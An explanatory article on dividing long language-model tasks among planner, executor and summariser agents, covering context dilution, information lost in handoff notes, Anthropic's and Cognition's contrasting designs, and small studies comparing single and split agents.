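# Planner, executor and summariser agents: how dividing a task among language models gains and loses information

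## What the three roles do and why long contexts cause errors

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and write a continuation of it. Developers also use them for jobs that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as researching a market or repairing a large piece of software. A developer can give the whole job to one model, or divide it so that one model plans, several others carry out the parts, and the results pass between them as short summaries. A model that does the whole job accumulates text as it works, and models make more mistakes as the text in front of them grows. Dividing the job reduces the text each model has to handle, but a model that works from a summary can't use details the summary leaves out.

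### Agents, tokens and context windows

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1.33 tokens per word, which makes *The Great Gatsby* roughly 64,000 tokens long. The context is all the text available to a model during one call: its standing instructions, the user's request, what it has written so far and what its tools have returned. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Windows have become very large. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of a million tokens, more than enough for *War and Peace* and equal to about 1,500 A4 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*.

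By itself, a model keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot act on anything. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent as a model that works in a loop of observation, reasoning, action and reflection. The model reads its context and writes an action, such as a web search or code to run. An ordinary program around the model performs the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of an action. Unless someone intervenes, the context only grows, because every result stays in it whether or not a later step needs it.

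### One request, three roles

The names of the roles vary between systems. In *GraphPlanner* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the planner breaks a complex query into smaller ones, the executor answers a query, and the summariser condenses several outputs into one coherent answer.

Suppose a traveller asks such a system which of six airlines gives the best refund to a passenger who falls ill before the flight. The planner receives this message and instructions for dividing the work. It returns six assignments of a few sentences each, one for each airline, to find the refund rules for illness, note the deadlines and the proof required, and report briefly. Each executor starts with a fresh context that contains its assignment and a description of its tools. In the usual design, this context does not include the traveller's message or the other executors' work. The executor searches for pages,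 reads them and writes a short note. The planner reads the six notes and decides whether to send out more assignments. Once it has enough information, the summariser receives the traveller's question and the notes, and writes the answer. Many systems merge some of these jobs, so that each executor condenses its own findings and the planner writes the final answer.

A handoff is the point where one agent continues from what another has passed on, and a handoff note is the text passed between them. The second agent uses the note in place of the full record, which is the complete log of what the first agent saw and did.

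Suppose each of the six airlines takes five tool calls, and each call returns 2,000 tokens of web page text. A single agent making all 30 calls has 60,000 tokens in its context by the time it compares the airlines, nearly the length of *The Great Gatsby*. With six executors, each has 10,000 tokens in its context. If each returns a 300-token note, the planner reads only 1,800 tokens, so the single agent's context is about 33 times as long. These figures leave out the request and the instructions, which both the planner and the single agent need.

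Everything outside those 1,800 tokens is lost to the planner. For example, an executor might omit a seemingly minor detail, such as one airline accepting a doctor's letter only if it is dated before departure. The single agent would still have that detail in its context when the traveller asks a follow-up question, but the planner has only the note, which gives no sign that anything is missing. Information can also be lost between the planner and the executors, because an assignment is a summary of the request. If the traveller mentioned holding a non-refundable ticket and the planner left that out, six executors will look up the wrong rule.

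Besides length, another reason to divide work is that a single agent with many competences runs into conflicts over its prompt, context and objectives, according to Qi and colleagues. For example, instructions that make a model a fussy reviewer may also make it a slow programmer. Cost is a further reason. Belcak and colleagues measured three models on rented servers and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. But Qi and colleagues warn that agents that depend on each other pass errors along, so one invented fact early on can corrupt all the later work that relies on it.

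Role-based designs date from 2023. CAMEL had one model play a user who gives instructions and another play an assistant who follows them. ChatDev simulated a software company in which models played the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and worked through a project by talking to each other. MetaGPT also simulated a software company, but its agents communicated more through written documents, such as requirements and designs, than through chat. AutoGen, from a team led by Microsoft researchers, was a general toolkit for building conversations among agents. ChatDev and MetaGPT were also among the early systems that researchers examined to learn how such designs fail. The original GPT-4, also from 2023, had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so a long job often had to be divided because it did not fit. Million-token windows have mostly removed that reason. The 60,000 tokens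 of the airline example fit easily, so the case for dividing them depends on how well a model uses a context that long.

### Why a long context causes errors

A model makes more errors as its context fills with material that the current step does not need, a problem called context dilution. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that the models it tested answered best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the context, and worst when it was in the middle.

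Later work shifted attention from the position of information in the context to the context's length. *Context Rot* (2025), a Chroma report by Kelly Hong and two co-authors, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models had to answer a question that only one sentence, hidden in a long text, could answer. The sentence and the question stayed fixed while the irrelevant text around them grew, so only length made the task harder. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question resembled the hidden sentence less closely. Adding sentences that resembled the answer but were wrong also lowered accuracy, and four lowered it more than one. For example, if the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, such a sentence might give advice from a college professor. The hidden sentence's position made no notable difference in this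 task.

Tests that a model can pass by matching keywords miss much of this. In a harder test called NoLiMa, a model might have to say which character has been to Helsinki when the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite NoLiMa results in which eleven of thirteen models scored less than half as much at 32,000 tokens as they had on short texts. GPT-4o's score dropped less than most, but it still fell from 99.3 to 69.7.

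Chroma also ran a test that looks more like an agent's situation. The researchers put each of 306 questions about long chat histories to the models twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with an extract of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. All the models did clearly better on the extract. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4, given the full history, wrongly replied that the dates were not in it.

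The researchers built the 300-token extracts from labels that marked where the answers lay in the 113,000-token record. An executor writing a handoff note has no such labels and has to guess what the next reader will need. The extract results are therefore close to a ceiling on what a note can achieve, and they don't prove that a 300-token note works better than the full record.

#### Length hurts even when the model finds the passage

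A long context can make a model less accurate even when the model can find the relevant passage, so better search would not fully solve the problem. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they had two small open models recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

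The researchers then replaced the distracting text with blank spaces. In their simplest example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 blank spaces inserted before the question, it restates all the conditions and calculates that x2 is 100, but then answers that x3 can't be determined because x2 is unknown. Accuracy still dropped when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. In that test, Llama lost 50 percentage points on a task of adding three numbers.

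The larger commercial models in the study lost less accuracy. GPT-4o kept a perfect score on the adding task and lost 7 points on school mathematics with 30,000 tokens of blank space, while Gemini 2.0's mathematics score improved. The large drops were therefore in the small models. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on the commercial models.

To remedy the drop, the researchers had the model recite the relevant facts, then solve the problem from the recitation alone, without the long context. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of the small model Mistral-7B on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method resembles a handoff from a reader to a solver, and it works because the recitation contains everything the solver needs. The researchers acknowledge that this requires the model to retrieve the facts almost perfectly in the first place.

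#### Earlier mistakes breed later ones

An agent's context includes its own past work, some of it wrong, as well as other people's documents. Even if context had no effect on accuracy, the chance of an error would grow with the length of the task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one error spoils the task, it completes t steps correctly with probability p^t. Its success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of failing within about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance within about 693.

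Sinha, Arun and colleagues derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and show that its assumption of a constant p is too optimistic. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

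To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' histories, inserting wrong totals at a rate they chose. For histories of the same length, the more wrong answers a history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed near-perfect for 100 turns on an error-free history, so larger size largely prevented the damage from length at this scale, but it did not prevent the damage from past errors. Thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer, did prevent it. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking enabled held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

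Leading models now generally reason in this way, so this source of error probably matters less than it did in 2025. A fresh context also removes it, because the bad examples are gone. Neither reasoning nor a fresh context corrects a wrong total that the next step has to build on, and a wrong figure in a handoff note will carry into later steps in the same way. The study scored each turn on whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

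### How the models of 2026 score

In newer models, these errors appear at greater lengths. GraphWalks, a test that still shows them, gives a model a long list of links between randomly named points and asks which points it reaches by following links outward from a given start. The website Agentpedia reports scores from the system card, a document on a model's testing, that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. The older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On an easier part of the test, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. These results are very good by the standards of 2025. Some of the decline may not be due to dilution, because, as Chroma points out, a longer list in GraphWalks is also a bigger network to search.

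Task difficulty also affects performance when the length is fixed. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports results for GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and several other models, with the synthetic tasks set at 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easier versions, but the scores of all of them fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A good score on finding a sentence in a long text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will reason over that text.

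In perhaps the most telling recent comparison, Belcak and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on seven long-document tests. Each model either received the whole input at once or used command-line tools to read selected parts from files, which kept its context short. Receiving the whole input almost never gave higher accuracy. Reading from files changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 percentage points, depending on the test, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. Some of that gain may come from the tools themselves, which can search and count more reliably than a model can.

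### Shortening a context without a second agent

According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5 can stay focused on a long task across millions of tokens, and it produces better work when it can consult its own notes. Its context window holds one million tokens, so a longer task won't fit all at once and something must shorten the context along the way. This doesn't require another agent.

The usual method is compaction, which replaces the older part of an agent's context with a summary. In the version that Belcak and colleagues tested, an agent works normally until its conversation passes a threshold, such as 36,000 tokens of a 48,000-token limit. It then summarises its progress, and the surrounding program opens a fresh conversation containing the original task and the summary. Compared with keeping the whole history, compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and by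 −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT 5.6 Sol, across six benchmarks of long tasks and various thresholds.

So the summaries did little harm, but neither did the full histories, perhaps partly because many of those histories were short. On the two coding benchmarks with reported lengths, the median uncompacted run peaked at between 17,000 and 32,000 tokens, well under the 60,000 in the airline example.

Compaction still loses information, and a second compaction loses more because it summarises a summary. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and must later report the result of a particular toss. No summary of fixed size can hold every result, so the agent will eventually fail unless the program also keeps the full record in a file that the agent can search.

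Anchan and Sen measured how errors increase on a bookkeeping task as a context fills. They treat compaction as losing information in the same way as a handoff between agents. The losses may differ in size, however, because an agent that compacts its own context can see the whole task when it decides what to keep, while an executor can see only its assignment.

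## Anthropic's research agents and Cognition's case for a single agent

In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published conflicting advice on whether to divide work among agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, posted an article by its co-founder Walden Yan titled "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The next day, Anthropic explained how it had built the multi-agent system behind Research, a feature that lets Claude search the web and a user's work documents to answer long questions. Both companies had run into the problem that one agent often doesn't know what another has found or decided. But Anthropic's agents mostly looked things up while Cognition's wrote software, which explains much of the disagreement.

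### How the Research system divides a question

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a user's question went first to the planner, which Anthropic calls the lead agent. The planner worked out an approach and saved its plan to a memory outside its context window. Claude's context window held 200,000 tokens at the time and the system cut off anything beyond that, so a plan kept only there might have been lost partway through a long job.

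The planner then started three to five executors at once (Anthropic calls them subagents). Each assignment gave an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Anthropic's engineers adopted these detailed assignments after shorter ones failed. When the planner wrote only something like "research the semiconductor shortage", one executor looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The executors couldn't see each other's searches, so they couldn't notice the overlap.

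The planner was also bad at matching the number of executors to the question. Early versions sometimes started 50 executors for a simple question, so the engineers wrote rules into its prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four executors with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten executors only for complex research.

Each executor started with short, broad queries, evaluated the results and narrowed its search, then returned a summary of its findings. An executor may use tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an online digest of the company's advice.

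The planner waited for the whole batch to finish before doing anything else. Meanwhile, it could not redirect an executor that had gone off track, the executors could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could delay the entire system. The planner then combined the findings and decided whether to start more executors. When it had enough information, a separate citation agent searched the underlying documents for the passage that supported each claim in the report.

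The citation agent was a useful safeguard because it worked from the documents as well as the notes. But its job was attribution, and a correct citation doesn't restore a qualification that an executor left out or make a poor source good. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents kept choosing content farms, sites written to rank high in search results, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. A planner that reads only condensed findings would probably have had trouble spotting this by itself. The engineers added advice on source quality to the prompts.

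### Passing files in place of retellings

When findings pass from executor to planner to final report, each agent restates what it received. Anthropic compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, source links, qualifiers and open questions are lost first, and a summary of a summary may contain only the conclusion.

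In the airline example, an executor might record that the airline accepts a doctor's letter if it is dated before departure, that this comes from the 2025 conditions of carriage, and that it is unclear whether the rule covers discounted tickets. A summary could shorten this to "the airline accepts a doctor's letter", and a second summary could turn that into "the airline gives refunds to passengers who fall ill". Each version is a fair summary of the one before, but a traveller who relied on the last one could lose the fare.

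Anthropic's remedy is to have an executor save its full output to a file or other external storage and give the planner only a reference to it. A later agent that needs the output opens the original. This also saves tokens, because the planner doesn't have to copy a long result through its own conversation. Anthropic recommends this especially for finished products such as code, reports and charts, which a general-purpose planner has little reason to rewrite.

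A reference preserves the information but doesn't ensure that the next agent reads it. That agent has to decide from a short description whether to open the file, and if it opens every file, it ends up with the long context that dividing the task was meant to prevent. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes a planner ending up with a long context by accident. Three agents worked in parallel and finished in about 12 minutes, where running them one after another would have taken around 25. While they were running, the planner suggested checking on them. The tool it used returned one agent's complete raw transcript, adding tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output to the planner's context.

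### How much of the gain comes from spending more

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as planner and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as executors outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. Judging by the wording, this is probably a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 38 points out of 100 or from 50 to 95. Anthropic did not publish the two scores or the number of questions, though its engineers had begun their testing with about 20.

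One question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team divided this into separate look-ups and found the answers, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed. This question suits a team especially well, and Anthropic does say that the system does best on questions with many independent directions.

The team also used far more computation. In Anthropic's usage data, an agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those averages, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The 90.2% figure therefore combines the effects of dividing the work and using more tokens.

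Anthropic's engineers wrote that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". In their analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

Even that is only a correlation. A run that ends early without an answer uses few tokens and fails, so part of the pattern would appear even if extra tokens didn't help longer runs. The analysis also can't show whether a team uses tokens more effectively than a single agent. That would require comparing them on the same token budget, which Anthropic didn't do. The engineers did find that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the token budget on Sonnet 3.7 did.

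There was still a practical reason to use a team in June 2025, because a single agent's context window filled up before it could use four times as many tokens. The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2025 blog post on the system, wrote that Anthropic had overcome his scepticism about multi-agent designs, and he saw their key benefit as managing the 200,000-token limit. A planner and five executors had 1.2 million tokens of context between them, only a little more than a single agent has today. A team also limits context dilution and saves time. Running executors and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, and a single agent using the same number of tokens would not save that time.

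### Cognition's argument about hidden decisions

*Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes the two rules in Yan's post. The first is to share each agent's full record, which Yan calls its trace, and not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

His example was a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps the screen to steer a bird through gaps between green pipes. A planner gives one executor the background and pipes and another the bird. The first misreads its assignment and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine two pieces that don't belong together. After a session with Yan, jxnl (2025) explains in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent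 systems* that important information gets lost between the agents, as in the game of telephone.

Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that the problem persists in a less obvious form even when both executors see the original request and can tell that the game is Flappy Bird. Both now make the right sort of thing, but the request doesn't specify whether the art is blocky or smooth, how large the bird is or how fast it falls, so each executor has to choose. One might space the pipes for a small, light bird while the other builds a large, heavy one. Neither has made a mistake, and the assignments didn't omit any information the planner had, because nobody had made these choices when the planner wrote them.

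This problem differs from the missing doctor's letter, where the information existed and a summary dropped it. In the game, the executors make the decisions as they work, so a better handoff note at the start can't contain them. Full traces can't either if the executors run at the same time, since each would need to read choices the other is still making. Following Yan's rules therefore means doing the work in order, with each step able to see every earlier decision, and he recommended doing this with a single agent in one continuous context.

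For tasks too long for one context, Yan suggested a separate model that compresses the history into its key events and decisions. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, objected that adding this model makes the design multi-agent. He has a point, and the compressor can drop details like any summariser. But it receives all the decisions together, so the design is unlikely to produce parts that don't fit together.

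Yan argued from examples and his company's experience, without a measured comparison. The Flappy Bird case shows convincingly how a divided task can go wrong, but not how often this happens or whether a planner that fixed the art style and the bird's size in advance would have prevented most of the trouble.

### Looking things up and making parts that fit

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its June 2025 post, where it warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It gave coding as an example, because most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

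LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, compared the two posts soon afterwards. According to Plushcap's summary of its article, multi-agent systems are easier to manage when the agents mainly read than when they mainly write, because reading is easier to do in parallel. Six executors can look up the refund rules of six airlines at once, since reading one airline's rules doesn't change another's. But programmers who edit the same program at the same time can easily break each other's work.

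The distinction is useful, but it is a rule of thumb. Agents that read also make hidden decisions. One executor may count a travel voucher as a refund while another counts only cash, and the planner will then compare six figures that don't measure the same thing. The output format in Anthropic's assignments helps because it settles some of these choices before the executors start. Writing can be safe to divide when something outside the agents fixes how the parts must fit together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that wrote parts of a mathematical proof in parallel from a list of exact statements, with a computer checking each part. For both reading and writing, the risk of dividing a task depends on how many unsettled choices the parts share, which is usually few for reading tasks and many for writing tasks.

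On this view, the two designs of 2025 were more similar than their titles suggest. In Anthropic's system, the executors only gathered material, one agent combined it into an answer, and a citation agent then added references. The two designs disagreed over whether the planner could work from condensed findings. Anthropic accepted that the planner would see a small part of what its executors had read, while Yan's rule required the planner to see everything. A planner with a 200,000-token window could not have followed that rule for a large research question.

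### Cognition's 2026 revision

Cognition (2026) announced a follow-up by Yan on 22 April 2026, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition says on its blog that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In these systems, one agent makes the changes, and others may read, criticise and advise.

In the most successful of these designs, a second agent called Devin Review examines the code that Devin has written. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), an account of the follow-up, reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a set of proposed changes to a project). About 58% of the bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

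Despite Yan's rule about full traces, the reviewer starts with none of the writer's context. It receives only the changes and reads whatever other code it needs. Cognition gives two main reasons. First, after hours of work, the writer's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and the reviewer avoids the context dilution they cause. Second, the reviewer hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it may question an insecure design that the writer adopted because the user asked for it. Some of its complaints will be wrong because it lacks those instructions, so Devin, which still has them, filters the complaints before acting on any.

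This handoff loses less information than it might seem to, because the reviewer receives the code itself rather than a description of it, much as in Anthropic's advice to pass files. The reviewer doesn't receive the reasoning behind the code, which is an advantage here. Cognition's figures don't show how large the advantage is, because they don't include the number of bugs the writer would find by checking its own work, or the number that both agents miss.

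Cognition had less success with a design in which a weaker model asks a stronger one for help. It paired its fast model SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SWE-1.5 was to consult when it got stuck, but SWE-1.5 was poor at knowing when it was stuck and what to ask. Sharing only part of its context might have left the adviser uninformed, so Cognition had SWE-1.5 share all of it and ask broad questions such as what to do next. When the answer depended on a file that SWE-1.5 had never opened, the adviser tended to speculate instead of telling SWE-1.5 to read the file and ask again. The newer SWE-1.6 does better, though still not as well as Cognition wants. Cognition saw real gains on difficult problems when it paired two leading models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

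Cognition has also partly adopted the design it once advised against. A manager Devin can now split a large job, such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, among child Devins that each work on a separate virtual machine. The children write code in parallel, so writing seems to stay single-threaded only within each part. Yan's original worry applies to the boundaries between the parts. According to ZenML, Cognition still considers it an open problem how a child should report a discovery that should change the other children's work.

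Cognition readily divides work among agents when they only need to read. Rickard's *Rebuilding Cognition's Agentic MapReduce* describes its system for finding security flaws in large programs. Many agents examine separate sections of the code, and another agent combines their findings into attacks that span several sections. More agents then check whether each attack would work. The combining agent depends on what the first agents report, so it could miss an attack that begins with a detail that looks harmless in its own section.

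### What Anthropic advises and finds in 2026

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved towards agents that write together. In February, Osmani (2026) reported in *Claude Code Swarms* that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had gained agent teams, in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that work in parallel. Teammates share a task list and message each other, whereas ordinary subagents only report back to the agent that started them.

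Anthropic warns in its documentation that agent teams add coordination overhead and use significantly more tokens than a single session. It recommends teams for work that teammates can do independently, and a single session or subagents when steps depend on each other or involve editing the same file. Much of this advice agrees with Yan's argument. Anthropic also describes teams as experimental and leaves them off by default. Planners still delegate too much at times, though less severely than in the 2025 case of 50 executors. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide to its November 2026 model, includes advice for sessions that start more subagents than the task needs.

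Experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 support the distinction between independent and dependent work. In one, from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Agents that searched assigned sections without talking to each other found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens, while the separate agents used 6.5 million, and about half of the group's finds were outside the core code where the separate agents had been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Comparing only the totals would therefore be as misleading as reporting a 90.2% gain with unequal budgets. The freedom to choose where to search still helped the group, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

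Agents did much worse when building one product together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs merged, but mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Assigning roles in the prompt, or naming one agent chief executive, made little difference.

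All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. Anthropic puts this down to the models' poor taste in games, so the division of work shouldn't be blamed for all of it. But the result does show that merging is a limited measure of coordination, since two pull requests can merge without conflict and still give the game a bird and a background that don't match.

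Letting agents talk doesn't guarantee that they share the information they need, either. In another of the August experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models in only 17 to 36%. Anthropic compares this with psychologists' finding that people in groups tend not to mention a fact that only they know, or drop it once the others seem to agree.

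## Separating the planner from the executor

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed over whether a planner can work without its executors' raw results, and both drew mainly on experience with their own products. Several smaller studies have looked at the question more directly by varying what passes between the planner and the executor.

### What a planner loses without the raw results

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, compared three designs. In the simplest, a single agent planned, called the tools and kept its own history. In a partly split design, a separate planner and executor shared one memory. A fully separated design also moved the memory out of both agents' contexts, so that they consulted it only when needed.

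The tasks came from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which connects a model to servers that each offer a set of related tools. In one task, a user wants to know why melanoma patients with the BRAF V600E mutation become resistant to treatment, and asks for recent papers, trials that are recruiting and reports of side effects, all with real identifiers. The agent also gets distractors, which are servers the task doesn't need. Ten distractors add more than 100 tools to those it must choose from. Sompalle used six settings, ranging from 6 to 25 distractors, and ran 15 tasks with each design in each setting.

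With few distractors, the single agent scored higher than full separation on all five measures of quality, each out of 10.

| Measure | Single agent | Full separation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy (correct values given to tools) | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Tool appropriateness (suitable tools chosen) | 7.80 | 6.94 |
| Grounding (answers supported by tool results) | 7.49 | 7.37 |
| Dependency awareness (steps respect what they need from each other) | 5.95 | 5.67 |
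| Planning effectiveness | 4.77 | 4.63 |

The two large gaps are in choosing tools and filling in their values, which often depend on exact details from earlier results. If a search returns the identifier of a clinical trial, a single agent can copy it into the next call, while a divided system first has to pass it along correctly. Sompalle's explanation is that GPT-4o, the model in all the runs, used the raw record of its earlier calls as working notes. This is plausible but can't be tested from the scores. The gaps in grounding and planning are under 0.15 points, too small to mean much with 15 tasks.

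More distractors slowed every design, but full separation slowed the least. Between 6 and 25 distractors, running time rose from 71 to 231 seconds for the single agent (3.24-fold), from 108 to 244 for the shared-memory design (2.26-fold) and from 189 to 260 for full separation (1.38-fold). Full separation's ratio is small partly because it was already slow with 6 distractors. The single agent was still the fastest with 25, though Sompalle counts the slower growth as a win for separation under heavy load. If the times kept growing at the same average rates, full separation would overtake the single agent at about 31 distractors, which is outside the range of the experiment.

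All three designs finished every task. This is a low bar, because an agent can finish a task with a poor answer.

Sompalle ranks the shared-memory design last, saying it has the costs of separate roles without the benefits. That may be right, but the figures support it only weakly. About 94% of the design's tool calls succeeded, and it didn't lead on any of the five quality measures. Full separation didn't lead on any of them either, and it was slower than the shared-memory design at both ends of the range.

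This is a small study of an old model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. On Wang and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.595 overall and GPT-5, which is no longer new either, scored 0.749. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on tasks that needed several servers than on tasks that needed one, while GPT-5 did equally well on both. A current model might therefore cope better with a crowded context and gain less from separating the planner from the executor. Larger comparisons of whole systems are a better guide for choosing a design.

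### A notebook that carries exact details

To avoid losing details, Anthropic had executors save their full output to files. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) tested a similar remedy, a shared notebook, on TravelPlanner. This test asks for plans for trips of three, five or seven days, using a database of about four million flights, hotels, restaurants and other entries. A plan passes only if it meets all the traveller's requirements and all the common-sense ones, such as a sensible route between cities.

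Their system has four executors, called experts, for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Every agent can read the experts' conversation, but each expert sees only the results of its own searches. Without a notebook, the agent that compiles the itinerary can take flight numbers and hotel names only from what the experts wrote in the conversation, and 17.5% of the plans contained at least one item that didn't exist in the database.

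With the notebook, the program copies every search result into a shared store as soon as an expert receives it. The expert doesn't choose what to keep, so it can't leave out a detail that seems minor. When the experts have finished, a component called the plan summariser passes the notebook and the traveller's request to the compiler. Despite its name, the plan summariser isn't a language model and doesn't condense anything, so the compiler can copy a hotel's name exactly.

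The experts don't read the notebook, so their contexts stay short. The long context moves to the compiler, which needs the details most. In Sompalle's shared-memory design, by contrast, the planner and executor used the same memory, which may partly explain why sharing helped in one study and not in the other.

The notebook reduced errors from invented details by 18% and more than halved errors in flight numbers. With GPT-4o, the plans met 39.8% of the traveller's individual requirements, up from 12.9%.

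#### Going back to an earlier decision

In those runs the experts ran in a fixed order, which causes trouble when a late choice affects an early one. In Ou and colleagues' example, the only restaurant with vegetarian food puts the trip over budget. A cheaper flight would solve the problem, but the transport expert has already run.

The researchers therefore added an orchestrator, a planner that decides which expert speaks next and can return to one that has already spoken. It reads the request and the conversation but not the notebook. On average it went back to the transport expert 0.66 times per trip and to the hotel expert 0.63 times, and hardly ever to the other two. The share of hotel constraints that the plans failed fell from 24.5% to 11.0%, and the share for transport fell by about 5 percentage points, but the share for restaurants rose from 3.9% to 6.3%. The improvements were in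 the areas the orchestrator revisited, which suggests that they came from the chance to reconsider.

| System | Final pass rate, GPT-4o | Final pass rate, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| Experts in fixed order, no notebook | 1.25% | – |
| Experts in fixed order, with notebook | 5% | 15% |
| Notebook and orchestrator | 6.25% | 25% |

Dividing the work among experts did not improve GPT-4o's results until the notebook was added. The success rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which fits a test of only 80 trips. If so, GPT-4o went from one successful trip to five, and the orchestrator accounts for only one of those. Claude's rise from six successful trips to twenty is more convincing.

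The full system also failed to deliver a plan more often. With Claude, it delivered plans for 87.5% of trips, compared with 91.25% for the single agent. Ou and colleagues suggest that the system was "trying harder" to resolve conflicts, but they also mention conversations being cut off, and returning to earlier experts uses up steps.

The single agent was TravelPlanner's original version, which had no notebook, and the budgets weren't matched. A single agent that saved its search results in the same way might close some of the gap.

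### An executor that works from the plan alone

The notebook carries results to the agent that writes the answer, but information also has to pass from the planner to the executor. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that puts almost all of this information in a written plan. The system runs engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded shell, using a program called Abaqus. One agent clarifies the problem with an engineer, another plans the simulation, and an executor builds it. All three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

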